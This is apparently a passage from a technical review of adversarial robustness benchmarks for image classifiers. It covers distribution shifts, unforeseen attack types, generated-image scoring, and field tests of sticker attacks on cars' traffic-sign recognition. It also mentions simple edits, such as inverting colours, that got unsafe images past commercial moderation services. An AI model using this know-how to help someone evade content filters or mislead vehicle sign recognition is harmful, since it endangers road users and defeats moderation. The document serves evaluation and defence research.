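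The published figures are consistent with this explanation. Swin-B classified 76.22% of ImageNet images correctly, and 54.41% correctly under the Probability Margin Attack. Its relative robustness was above 59%, so at least 4.6 points of that figure must come from wrong answers that the attack failed to change. These make up at least 19% of all its wrong answers. On the web subset, the same attack left only 16.64% of all its answers unchanged, so its answers there were on average no more stable than its wrong answers on ImageNet.

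Xie and colleagues tried to avoid the mismatch by testing CLIP, which does not depend on ImageNet's categories. CLIP had to match each image in a batch of 32 web images to its caption. It was right 73.74% of the time without an attack. The Probability Margin Attack reduced its accuracy to 21.16% at a budget of 1/255 and 5.45% at 3/255.

This shows that a model can be fragile on web images even when every image has a correct answer. It doesn't show how much of the drop in the ImageNet models came from missing categories, because the model and task are different and there is no matching CLIP test on ImageNet. A more direct check would be to have people find and label the web images that show an ImageNet category, then measure robust accuracy on those alone.

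### Familiar categories in unfamiliar images

OODRobustBench, a benchmark from Li and colleagues, avoids the problem of missing categories because all its test images have labels from the categories that the models learned. The images differ from the training images in other ways, called distribution shifts.

The benchmark covers 23 dataset shifts. Eight are collections of new images, four for each of two original test sets. The four for ImageNet are a rebuilt test set, images chosen because several standard networks misclassified them, artistic renditions, and objects photographed from random angles against random backgrounds. The other 15 shifts are kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and low contrast, each at five levels of severity.

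Testing one model takes 80 runs: one on the original images, four on the new collections and 75 on the corrupted images. AutoAttack was too slow for this, so Li and colleagues used MM5, an attack about 32 times faster. On the public RobustBench models, robust accuracy measured with MM5 differed from that measured with AutoAttack by an average of 0.16 points. On ten models tested with shifted images, it was 0.1 to 0.4 points higher with MM5, a difference far too small to affect the main results.

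They tested 706 models, 187 of them from RobustBench or other published work and the rest trained for the study. In separate tests, they kept the original images but changed the attack in six ways. The table gives the average drop in robust accuracy, in percentage points, for the three main groups of models.

| Training set and budget | Models | Drop on shifted images | Drop under changed attacks |
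|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 396 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 239 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 56 | 27 | 22 |

These averages combine shifts with very different effects. On CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, robust accuracy fell by 38 points on artistic renditions, 32 under low contrast and 30 under fog. The averages also depend on how the benchmark weights the shifts. The new collections together make up half the score and the corruptions the other half, so artistic renditions count almost four times as much as fog. A company that uses cameras outdoors would want different weights.

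Part of each drop is ordinary error, since models also misclassify more unaltered images after a shift. The leading ImageNet model, a Swin-L, fell from 78.92% to 45.84% in clean accuracy and from 59.82% to 23.59% in robust accuracy. The attack overturned about 24% of its correct answers on the original images and about 49% on the shifted images, so the answers it still got right after the shift were easier to attack. These results also show that robustness can fall steeply even when every image belongs to a category the model knows.

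### Predicting the score after a shift

Robust accuracy on the original images predicts robust accuracy well after most dataset shifts, with a straight line through the models' scores explaining more than 90% of the variation. The exceptions include noise, fog, low contrast and the collections of artistic and deliberately difficult images. For these, the fit worsened when Li and colleagues left out the weakest models, so the line is least reliable for the stronger models that a buyer would consider.

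The lines are disappointingly flat. On ImageNet, a ten-point gain in robust accuracy on the original images goes with a gain of only about one point on foggy images. Li and colleagues extended the lines to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on the original images. They predict that its robust accuracy on shifted images would be at most 66% for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, 71% for CIFAR-10 under L2, and 43% for ImageNet.

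The 43% figure is a long extrapolation. It is based on 56 models, the best of which scores about 60%, and assumes that the same line continues for another 40 points. Models trained with new methods could also fall off that line. The figure still gives a useful sense of scale, since going from the best ImageNet model's 23.59% to 43% would take about two points of ordinary robust accuracy for every point gained on shifted images.

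Models with higher scores lose more points on shifted images, which Li and colleagues describe as diminishing returns. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, and the lowest-scoring one they list fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. However, the better model kept a slightly larger share of its original score (63% versus 58%) and remained far ahead.

Some models depart sharply from the trend. One CIFAR-10 model had an ordinary robust accuracy of 60.9% but lost 46 points when Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images, while the average loss was 9. It also lost 43 points under impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and 38 under shot noise, which imitates the graininess of a photo taken in low light. Its overall rank fell from 22nd to 57th. Li and colleagues did not establish the cause. A buyer could not have predicted these losses from the trend line, so the line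 cannot replace a test on the kinds of images the product will receive.

Resistance to natural shifts and resistance to attacks are also separate properties. A model designed to handle corrupted images had clean accuracy of 96.5% on the original CIFAR-10 images and 83.5% on the shifted ones, better than any of the leading adversarially trained models, but its robust accuracy was 1.0% on the original images and 0.5% on the shifted ones.

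Li and colleagues also looked for a way to predict robust accuracy on new images without labels. They measured how often two models gave the same answer to the attacked images. Agreement on the original images explained 99% of the variation in agreement on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and 95% on images with impulse noise. Earlier research had used the same pattern to estimate ordinary accuracy without labels. A tester with unlabelled web images might therefore be able to estimate robust accuracy instead of only relative robustness. However, the experiment covered only two shifts, and all the images belonged to the ten CIFAR-10 categories.

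### Changing the attack on the same images

Two of the six changed attacks use the same kinds of size limit as the leaderboard. One has a larger budget and the other a different norm, so a model trained against L-infinity changes of 8/255 faces L-infinity changes of 12/255 and L2 changes of 0.5. The other four shift colours, bend the image slightly, or limit the change by a measure of how different two images look to people.

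Ordinary robust accuracy was a good predictor of robustness to a larger perturbation budget, a different norm and, perhaps surprisingly, shifted colours. But for CIFAR-10 models trained under L-infinity, it was almost unrelated to resistance to bending or to the stronger of the two attacks with a perceptual limit. A model's leaderboard rank can therefore be a poor guide to how it handles changed attacks. One model ranked 70th on the original test but third overall because it did unusually well against these attacks.

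The predicted ceilings are 52%, 35% and 52% for the three groups in the table. The lowest is for CIFAR-10 models trained under L2, which also had the largest average drop.

### Unseen domains and an unseen hospital

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, a study with a similar aim, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) reached the more hopeful conclusion that robustness does carry over to new kinds of images. They trained each model on several sources, or domains, and tested it on another it had never seen. For example, the PACS dataset contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same categories, so a model might learn from three of these styles and be tested on the fourth.

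The models were ResNet-50 networks pretrained to classify ImageNet. During further training, half the loss came from unaltered images and half from images attacked with five steps of PGD. The table gives the results under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 2/255. TerraIncognita contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at different sites. CAMELYON17 contains microscope images of tissue, and the model has to detect whether each contains a tumour. Its training images came from four hospitals and its test images from a fifth.

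| Dataset | Clean, familiar domains | Robust, familiar domains | Clean, unseen domain | Robust, unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.83% | 76.00% | 75.29% | 56.69% |
| OfficeHome | 72.04% | 52.32% | 52.19% | 34.03% |
| VLCS | 79.70% | 58.76% | 69.15% | 47.12% |
| TerraIncognita | 71.62% | 52.85% | 27.53% | 3.96% |
| CAMELYON17 | 95.31% | 83.33% | 91.41% | 61.04% |

Except on TerraIncognita, robust accuracy fell by 12 to 22 points, similar to the average drops of 18 to 27 points in OODRobustBench. The two studies differ mainly in their baseline. Alhamoud and colleagues report a large gain, to between 34% and 61%, because they compare against models without adversarial training, whose robust accuracy on unseen domains was below 1%, whereas the same result is a large loss when compared with the score on familiar images, as Li and colleagues do. A buyer who has a score from familiar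 images and wants to know what to expect elsewhere needs Li and colleagues' comparison.

The studies also differ in design. Training on several domains may teach a model to ignore superficial differences in style, whereas nearly all leaderboard models learn from a single collection. Alhamoud and colleagues used a budget of 2/255, which is a quarter of the usual budget for CIFAR-10 and half the usual budget for ImageNet, although they report similar trends at 4/255. They tested a few kinds of model on five datasets, while Li and colleagues tested hundreds of models on many more shifts.

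TerraIncognita shows that robustness may not carry over to a new domain even when a model is trained on several. Clean accuracy at the new site was only 27.53%, and the attack turned 86% of the correct predictions into wrong ones, compared with 26% at the familiar sites. The hospital result is also worrying, because an ordinary accuracy check at the new hospital would not have revealed the loss of robustness. Robust accuracy fell by 22 points, while clean accuracy fell by less than four.

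Alhamoud and colleagues also compared ordinary PGD training with TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's outputs for the original and the attacked image. TRADES gave higher robust accuracy on all five datasets, in both the familiar domains and the unseen one. This agrees with the trend lines in OODRobustBench. Improving a model's robustness on familiar images is worthwhile, even if only part of the gain carries over to unfamiliar ones.

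They found no easy way to predict how much certified robustness will survive on new kinds of images. Photographs were the PACS domain furthest from the other three by Fréchet inception distance, a common measure of how different two sets of images look, yet the certificates from randomized smoothing held up best on photographs. For small shifts in the position of the image, the average certified radius was even slightly larger on photographs than in the domains the model had trained on. Testers therefore still need to measure robustness on new images, even if they look similar to the old ones.

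### The amount of training data

If models fail because images are unfamiliar, training on billions of images might help. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) tested 36 published models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The tests used ImageNet pictures altered with random colour changes, semi-transparent geometric patterns and pasted objects, as well as corrupted images and artistic renditions. The changes had no size limit, and none were tailored to the model under test.

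On average, models with ten times as much training data had an attack success rate 3.2 points lower, and models with ten times as many parameters had one 13.4 points lower. But large models usually get large training sets, so the first figure partly reflects model size. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, they got

$$\text{attack success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

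with the success rate in per cent. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images is a factor of about 18,000. The simple estimate would credit this with a drop of 13.5 points, and the joint estimate with only 2. The exact split is uncertain because there were only 36 models, which also differed in architecture, training method and the quality of their data.

The quality of training data seems to matter more than the quantity. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an average attack success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data did almost as well. Models trained on less selective collections of web images and captions mostly did worse than expected from the amount of data.

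This result doesn't show how these models would perform against PGD or AutoAttack. A random colour change tests tolerance to unusual images, and the CIFAR-10 model that performed well on corrupted images had almost no robust accuracy against an attack that searched for errors. Among adversarially trained models, Li and colleagues found that additional training images did improve robust accuracy on both original and shifted images. On shifted images, adding computer-generated training images helped about as much as adding real ones.

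### Scoring a model on generated images

An image generator can supply an unlimited number of test images without anyone having to collect or label them. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, use one to estimate a model's robustness over everything the generator can produce. The generator turns a list of random numbers and a chosen category, such as "cat", into a picture. The tester gives the picture to the classifier and computes

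$$g(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;\max(p_y - p_m,\,0)$$

where p_y is the classifier's confidence in the correct category and p_m its confidence in the strongest rival, both between 0 and 1. If the classifier gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.2, the result is 1.25 × 0.5, or 0.63. A wrong answer scores zero. The GREAT Score is the average of g over many generated images, usually 500. It takes one query per image and no attack, which made it 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack on the same images.

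Li, Chen and Ho present the score as a certificate that the smallest L2 change that causes an error is, on average, at least as large as the score. The constant comes from averaging over Gaussian noise. If a lead between −1 and 1 is averaged over noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average can change by at most √(2/π), or about 0.80, per unit of distance. Eliminating an averaged lead of 0.5 therefore takes a change of at least 0.63.

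However, the score uses the classifier's output on each image without averaging over noise, so the bound can fail. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 does not affect the model's predictions or the smallest change to each image that would cause an error, but it raises the score for each correct prediction to about 1.25. An undefended CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy and nearly 100% confidence in every prediction would score about 1.19, although the HopSkipJump attack found errors in undefended networks at a median distance of 0.13.

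Li, Chen and Ho's results show that the score depends heavily on the scale of the outputs. One model's score rose from 0.507 to 1.216 when they changed only the function that converts its logits into confidences, a change that does not alter any of its answers. In their experiments, the scores stayed below the size of the changes a strong attack needed, but all of the CIFAR-10 models were robust models, which tend to be underconfident. The score is better understood as a measure of a model's confidence in its correct answers than as a proof of robustness.

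It can still be useful for ranking similar models. On 17 CIFAR-10 models, its rank correlation with RobustBench was 0.66, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation rose to 0.90 after calibration, which chooses the conversion from logits to confidences so that the scores rank the models in nearly the same order as an attack on the generated images does. But calibration requires the tester to run that attack, which loses much of the method's speed advantage.

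The paper's scores for five ImageNet models have a rank correlation of 0.8 with the leaderboard. Eight of the 120 possible orders of five models match the leaderboard at least this closely, so a random order would do so about 7% of the time.

The formal guarantee about sample size is also weak at the size they used. It requires

$$n \ge \frac{32e\,\ln(2/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

images for the average to be within ε of its true value with probability 1 − δ, where e is 2.718 and ε here is an error in the score. At 95% confidence, 500 images guarantee only that the error is below 0.80, on a scale that ends at 1.25. An error of at most 0.05 would need about 128,000 images. The formula is very cautious, though. An ordinary standard error for 500 images is at most 0.03, and the scores in the experiments were stable at that size.

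No method that uses different images should be expected to match RobustBench's ranking exactly. Even AutoAttack, when run on the generated images, ranked the 17 CIFAR-10 models with a correlation of only 0.73 to the leaderboard. Rankings can also change between samples of images from the same source. When Li, Chen and Ho drew 10,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images at random 100 times, the average correlation with the full ranking was 0.91. The number of images therefore matters when ranking models with similar scores, although it made little difference to the overall level on CC1M.

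### An audit of face recognition services

The GREAT Score needs only a model's outputs, so it can also be applied to commercial services. Li, Chen and Ho used it on six services that estimate gender from a photograph. They generated 500 faces for each of four groups (old, young, with glasses and without glasses), so they did not have to upload pictures of real people.

| Service | Overall | With glasses | Without glasses | Young | Old |
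|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 1.048 | 0.931 | 1.134 | 1.029 | 1.097 |
| ARSA | 0.953 | 0.739 | 1.082 | 0.958 | 1.033 |
| Luxand | 0.944 | 0.673 | 1.010 | 0.912 | 1.091 |
| DeepFace | 0.872 | 0.763 | 0.969 | 0.774 | 0.979 |
| BetaFace | 0.783 | 0.547 | 0.973 | 0.662 | 0.950 |
| Inferdo | 0.580 | 0.458 | 0.669 | 0.487 | 0.707 |

Every service scored lower on faces with glasses. Comparisons between services are less reliable, because a service that always reports high confidence scores high whether or not it is robust. Comparing groups within one service partly avoids this problem, because the same software produces all the confidence values.

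Li, Chen and Ho checked the group differences for DeepFace with the Square attack, using up to 100 queries per image. Robust accuracy was 65.8% for faces with glasses and 89.0% for faces without; it was 72.6% for young faces and 84.4% for old ones. The score had ranked both pairs in the same order.

This audit used another gender classifier's labels for the generated faces as the correct answers. If that classifier makes more mistakes on faces with glasses, the services will appear less robust on that group even when they are right. Having people label a few hundred of the faces would show how much this affects the results.

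### Whether the generated images are valid

All these results depend on the generator. Li, Chen and Ho repeated the CIFAR-10 ranking with six generators and found that better generators produced rankings closer to RobustBench's. They measured quality by the Inception Score, which is high when a standard classifier recognises the generated images confidently and the images cover many categories. The score does not directly measure whether the images resemble those that a product will receive. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 produces images like those in CIFAR-10, so it can increase the number of test images without making them more like the pictures on the web.

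Software engineers use test-input generators to search for images that make a model fail, rather than to sample typical images. Some of these programs change the brightness or angle of existing pictures. Others alter a description of the image, such as the curves in a handwritten digit, or adjust the random numbers that go into an image generator. The programs keep the changes that bring the model closer to an error, much as the Square attack does.

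A generated image is a valid test only if it belongs to the task and its intended label is correct. In digit classification, a tangle of lines unrecognizable as a digit fails the first condition, and an intended 3 that looks like an 8 fails the second. Searching for images that the model misclassifies makes such cases more likely, because turning a 3 into an 8 is an easy way to change the model's prediction. A small perturbation budget normally prevents this by keeping each image close to an original, but images generated from scratch have no original.

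Testers therefore need people to review the images, including those the model classified correctly. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images and the model appears to get 300 wrong. Reviewers accept 200 of these 300 as valid, along with 650 of the other 700. The true failure rate is 200 out of 850, or 23.5%. Without review, the tester would report 30%. Reviewing only the failures and still dividing by 1,000 would give 20%.

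Zimmerli and colleagues ran a small check of this kind on their geometric patterns. Six people sorted 25 images at each of four levels of opacity into ten categories. They were right more than 93% of the time even when the pattern was about half opaque, so most of the images were valid. At that opacity, the best models still misclassified about 13% of the images that people recognised.

However, people do not always agree on how to label generated images, as Reznik and colleagues found with pictures that two robust models had classified differently. A search for errors tends to produce images near the boundary between two categories, and some of these may have no correct label to test against.

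## Experiments with attack types absent from training

A model that withstands all pixel changes of up to 4/255 may still fail when an image is warped, tinted or overlaid with a pattern. OODRobustBench showed this gap for warped images, and several other benchmarks measure it more broadly, using types of attack the models were not trained against.

### What a norm leaves out

An attacker usually needs a person to still recognise what the altered image shows. Nobody can write that condition as a formula, so researchers limit the norm of the change instead. A small enough change to every pixel almost always leaves the content intact, and a program can check the limit instantly. But the limit also excludes many changes that look harmless. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change pixel values along a sharp black-and-white edge by 255, about 32 times the usual limit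 for CIFAR-10.

Some attackers have no need to hide the alteration. As Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, point out, people who post forbidden pictures only need viewers to make out the content, however obvious the editing. The main alternatives to small pixel changes are:

- **Spatial warps.** The attacker moves pixels short distances in directions that vary smoothly across the image.
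- **Colour changes.** The attacker shifts the colours, by different amounts in different places.
- **Synthetic weather.** The attacker adds fog or snow and adjusts its density or the brightness of each flake.
- **Patches.** The attacker changes one small region as much as they like and leaves the rest alone.
- **Overlays and collages.** The attacker blends the image with patterns, icons or other photographs.

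PGD works for many of these attacks too. The attacker writes the altered image as A(x, δ), where δ holds the settings of the alteration, such as the brightness of each snowflake, instead of changes to pixel values. PGD then searches for the settings that raise the loss most, within a limit on the size of δ. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), light snow with flakes optimised this way exposed more weaknesses than heavy snow with random flakes.

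### Holding attacks back

Kang and colleagues reserved six attacks for testing and asked developers not to train on them: warps, fog, snow, striped Gabor noise, changes to the compressed JPEG version of an image, and pixel changes with a limit on their total size (the L1 norm). They trained 48 models on 100 ImageNet categories, using different attacks and sizes.

Fog density and warp distance have no common unit, so they calibrated each attack against models trained to resist it. The smallest size was one that cost such a model almost no accuracy. They kept doubling the size until the model's accuracy fell below 25% or people could no longer recognise the images. From this range, they chose six sizes at which accuracy declined in roughly the same way as under L-infinity attacks. The score for attack A is

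$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the tested model's accuracy at size εₖ and ATA is the best accuracy of any model trained against that same attack. Against Gabor noise, the specially trained models average 61.5% over the six sizes. A model that averages 30% therefore scores 49.

OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the project, reports that testing too narrow a range of attack sizes can reverse the conclusions. One model trained against L2 attacks seemed to resist warps well until Kang and colleagues tried larger ones.

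The table gives some of their results. The last column is the average score over the six reserved attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L-infinity | Score against reserved attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
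| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Moderate L-infinity training tripled the score against unseen attacks. Raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 then added 17 points against L-infinity attacks but lowered the score against unseen attacks by about 5. Testing with only L-infinity attacks would therefore have favored the model that was weaker against unseen ones. L2 training did better than L-infinity training against unseen attacks, even among models with similar clean accuracy. Training under both norms took twice as much computation as L2 training and raised the best score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

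### The larger benchmark

In a 2023 revision of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the set to 19 attacks and moved to the full ImageNet. Developers may tune their defences on 11 of the attacks but not on the eight core ones, which include warps, snow, pixelation and overlaid coloured polygons. The score is now the average accuracy under the eight core attacks at a medium size.

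People could still label most of the attacked images correctly. Majority votes of four raters were right on 91.2% of them, compared with 95.4% of clean images. Accuracy was lowest on "glitch", an attack that shifts the colours within horizontal bars. Raters labelled only 80.2% of those images correctly and marked 16% as corrupted or ambiguous, so a perfect score on that attack is not achievable.

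An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 1.6%, one trained under L-infinity scored 10.0%, and one trained under L2 scored 13.9%. L2 training does not always have an advantage, though. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models trained on a very large set of generated images, the two norms gave almost the same result (51.2% for L2 and 51.5% for L-infinity).

DINOv2 scored highest among the ImageNet models, at 27.7%, although its developers had not trained it adversarially. PGD with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 reduced its accuracy to 15.3%, compared with 58.0% for a leading adversarially trained model. Kaufmann and colleagues concluded that a model can do well against unforeseen attacks without being robust to norm-bounded ones.

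Their own follow-up test weakens this example. The two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 0%, even at 2/255, so ordinary PGD had been failing for reasons unrelated to robustness. The eight core attacks also rely on ordinary PGD, so some of the 27.7% may reflect a poor search. How much is unknown until someone repeats the test with a stronger search.

### How an average hides the worst case

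An attacker who can choose between attacks will use whichever works best. This made-up example shows the accuracy of two models under four attacks.

| Attack | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | 70% | 50% |
| Colour changes | 75% | 50% |
| Fog | 65% | 48% |
| Warps | 2% | 44% |
| **Average** | **53%** | **48%** |
| **Worst attack** | **2%** | **44%** |

Model A has the better average, but an attacker who tries warps will defeat it almost every time. Even model B's 44% is optimistic if the attacker can choose a different attack for each image, because in this example the four attacks together could succeed on every test image.

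In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in real defences. They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types: three limited by norms, two kinds of warp, two changes to the JPEG version, colour shifts, and changes limited by how different the image looks to people. Each attack type had 20 strengths, making 180 attacks per model and 2,880 evaluations in all. No model had trained on the full set of attacks.

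As in the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, the score is a model's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a network trained specifically against the attack being tested. The best average score was 67.76, for a model trained under three norms at once. The best worst-case score was 3.30, for a different model. Because the specially trained network's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a score of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten categories.

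It is not very surprising for a network under attack to do worse than random guessing. A random guesser ignores the image, so no attack can affect it, while small pixel changes already reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to 0%. The comparison with the specially trained networks is more important, because their results show that much higher accuracy was possible against the same attack, at least for a model whose developer had anticipated it.

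Warps were the hardest type of attack to resist. Against one kind of warp, no model averaged more than 38.48 over the 20 attack strengths. Common ways of improving a model did not raise the worst-case score. When Dai and colleagues trained models for longer, the average score generally rose but the worst-case score fell. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average but left the worst case about the same.

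Testing required so much computation that Dai and colleagues used only CIFAR-10 and ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks for each norm. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, still ranks worst-case robustness to many attacks as the most significant research gap and names MultiRobustBench as the closest attempt to address it.

### Images edited to pass a content filter

Stimberg and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, based their benchmark on edits similar to those they had seen people use against the company's image filters. It includes 22 kinds of edit, such as overlaid icons and text, collages, colour changes and artistic styles. Developers may train on 19 of them. The three reserved for testing are a coloured pattern over the image, low-contrast triangles, and a collage with distorted perspective.

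They applied the edits to ImageNet pictures and grouped 207 of the categories into 16 broad ones, such as "dog", because people struggle to tell breeds apart in heavily edited pictures. For each edit, they searched for the settings that most reduced one model's accuracy, then looked at 50 examples and accepted the settings only if at most two were unrecognisable. A model gets credit for an image only if it classifies it correctly under all three reserved edits. This is stricter than taking the worst of three averages, because the attacker can choose the most damaging edit for each image.

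Training on the 19 permitted edits produced high accuracy on those edits, but the gains carried over only partly to the three reserved edits. Adding an edit to the training set sharply raised accuracy on a reserved edit if the two were related, but otherwise hardly helped. A 200-layer ResNet trained on all 19 edits did worse than several larger, newer models trained on none of them. Adversarial training with L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255 reduced accuracy on the reserved edits.

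The benchmark probably understates what a determined attacker could do, because all its edited images are fixed in advance rather than adapted to the model under test. Even simple edits can be enough. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, got some unsafe images past three commercial moderation services by inverting or removing the colours.

### Training on many attacks at once

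If robustness to one attack carries over poorly to others, a developer can train on as many attacks as possible. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, trained on 21 attacks. They first measured how the attacks interact by briefly training a robust CIFAR-10 model on one attack at a time. Training on a norm-bounded attack improved robustness to most other attacks, but training on most of the other attacks reduced robustness to norm-bounded ones. Across all pairs of attacks, the losses in robustness outweighed the gains.

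Their method picks one attack at each training step, favouring those that have recently improved overall robustness. It raised the model's average robust accuracy, half of which comes from the three norms, from 33.5% to 51.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 82.9% to 85.3%. Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from the variety of attacks rather than how they were chosen, since picking attacks at random reached 51.4%.

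The model had trained on all 21 attacks, so the 51.8% does not measure its resistance to unforeseen ones. The 21 include all eight core attacks from the benchmark by Kaufmann and colleagues, so that benchmark can no longer test this model fairly. Wang and colleagues also added the attacks to the training in groups, which gives limited evidence about unseen attacks. Accuracy against a group of bars, whirlpools and dots fell slightly when they added edge, fog and texture attacks, and improved clearly only when they added the group itself.

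The number of attack types in a study can also overstate their variety. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) counts 23 types of perturbation, but 12 of these are the four AutoAttack searches under each of three norms, and the other 11 are ordinary corruptions such as blur and snow. The study therefore searches for worst-case perturbations under only three norms.

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, built a network that takes the expected attack size as an additional input. It matched or beat separate models, each trained for one attack size, with only 4.6% more parameters. This helps with attacks of unfamiliar size, but not necessarily with unfamiliar types. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) assumes that new types will keep appearing after a model is in use, and proposes quick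 updates that preserve its robustness to earlier ones. These updates shorten the time a model is exposed to a new attack, but the developer has to learn of the attack first.

### Whether norm-bounded tests are still worth running

Norm-bounded tests are precise in that two laboratories using an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allow exactly the same changes, whereas two fog attacks may differ in density and texture. A shared budget also makes a leaderboard like that of Croce and colleagues possible. The limit's simple mathematical form makes it much easier to prove that an image is safe.

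Supporters can also defend the test as a minimum requirement. Anyone who can upload an edited file can upload one with small pixel changes, so a model that fails the test is insecure in that setting, even if it scores well on other tests.

The evidence only partly supports critics who say that passing a norm-based test predicts little about other attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues found that, among adversarially trained models, robustness under a norm correlates with their score for unforeseen attacks. Moderate norm training also greatly improved resistance to the attacks that Kang and colleagues held out of training. A large difference in norm robustness, such as between an undefended and a defended model, therefore helps predict resistance to other attacks. A lead of a few points near the top of a leaderboard does not, because further L-infinity training can raise the norm score while lowering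 the others.

The minimum-requirement argument is weakest for content filters. Stimberg and colleagues' results suggest that training a filter to resist small pixel changes could make it easier to evade with an image editor. If most people trying to get past the filter use image editors and few of them compute gradients, this training would do more harm than good.

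## Studies of deployed systems

Deployed classifiers usually work alongside fixed rules, other models and sometimes human reviewers. An attacker has to get past all of these, but may also find a part that is easier to fool than the main classifier. Researchers have tested only a few products, mostly without access to their internals, so there is less evidence about deployed systems than about benchmark models.

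### Traffic signs and real cars

Many new cars read road signs with a camera behind the windscreen and show them on the dashboard. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported printed signs that consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test on four car models from 2023 and 2024.

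Wang and colleagues chose three academic attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that had already transferred between research models. Each attack uses printed stickers to stop the system from detecting a sign. The code was not public, so they rebuilt the attacks with advice from the inventors and crafted each one on two surrogate models. They used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. One car recognised both kinds and the other three recognised one each, which gave five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two surrogate models, this made 30 combinations.

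For each combination, the researchers drove past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it. All four cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, both against stop signs in the same car, it worked on all three drives. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. The published rates also poorly predicted which attack would work. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car. The two successful combinations used RP2 and SIB, which had published rates of 18.9% and 46.1%.

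Three drives are too few to rule out an occasional success, because an attack that fails in all three could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure includes every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

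### How a car's memory changes the result

Wang and colleagues then investigated why the attacks did so poorly. They displayed a sign in front of each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still registered the sign because they had stored it with its location and cleared it only after passing that place.

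With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to fool the system during the whole approach, because one correct reading is enough. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that does not exist needs to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the system to store a sign. If fⱼ is the attack's success rate in stretch j, then

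$$\text{hiding}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j,\qquad \text{appearing}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, hiding a sign works 3% of the time and making one appear works 97% of the time. Earlier papers averaged the success rate over all camera frames, which gives 50% for both.

The table applies the formula to hiding attacks on stop signs, using research models and printed signs outdoors. The transfer columns average the results on six target models.

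| Attack | White-box, average over frames | White-box, with memory | Transfer, average over frames | Transfer, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An average success rate can mislead by hiding differences between distances. When the attacker had full access to the model, RP2 succeeded in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, where the system could read the sign and store it.

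The formula probably overstates how hard hiding is, because it treats the stretches as independent. Stickers that fool a camera at one distance are likely to also fool it a little further on. The road tests suggest the same, since every combination either always worked or always failed.

Memory also cannot fully explain the low success rate on real cars. All six stop-sign attacks failed on the one car without memory, and the car that two attacks fooled had memory. Wang and colleagues describe memory as only one potential major factor, and they could not inspect the systems to find others.

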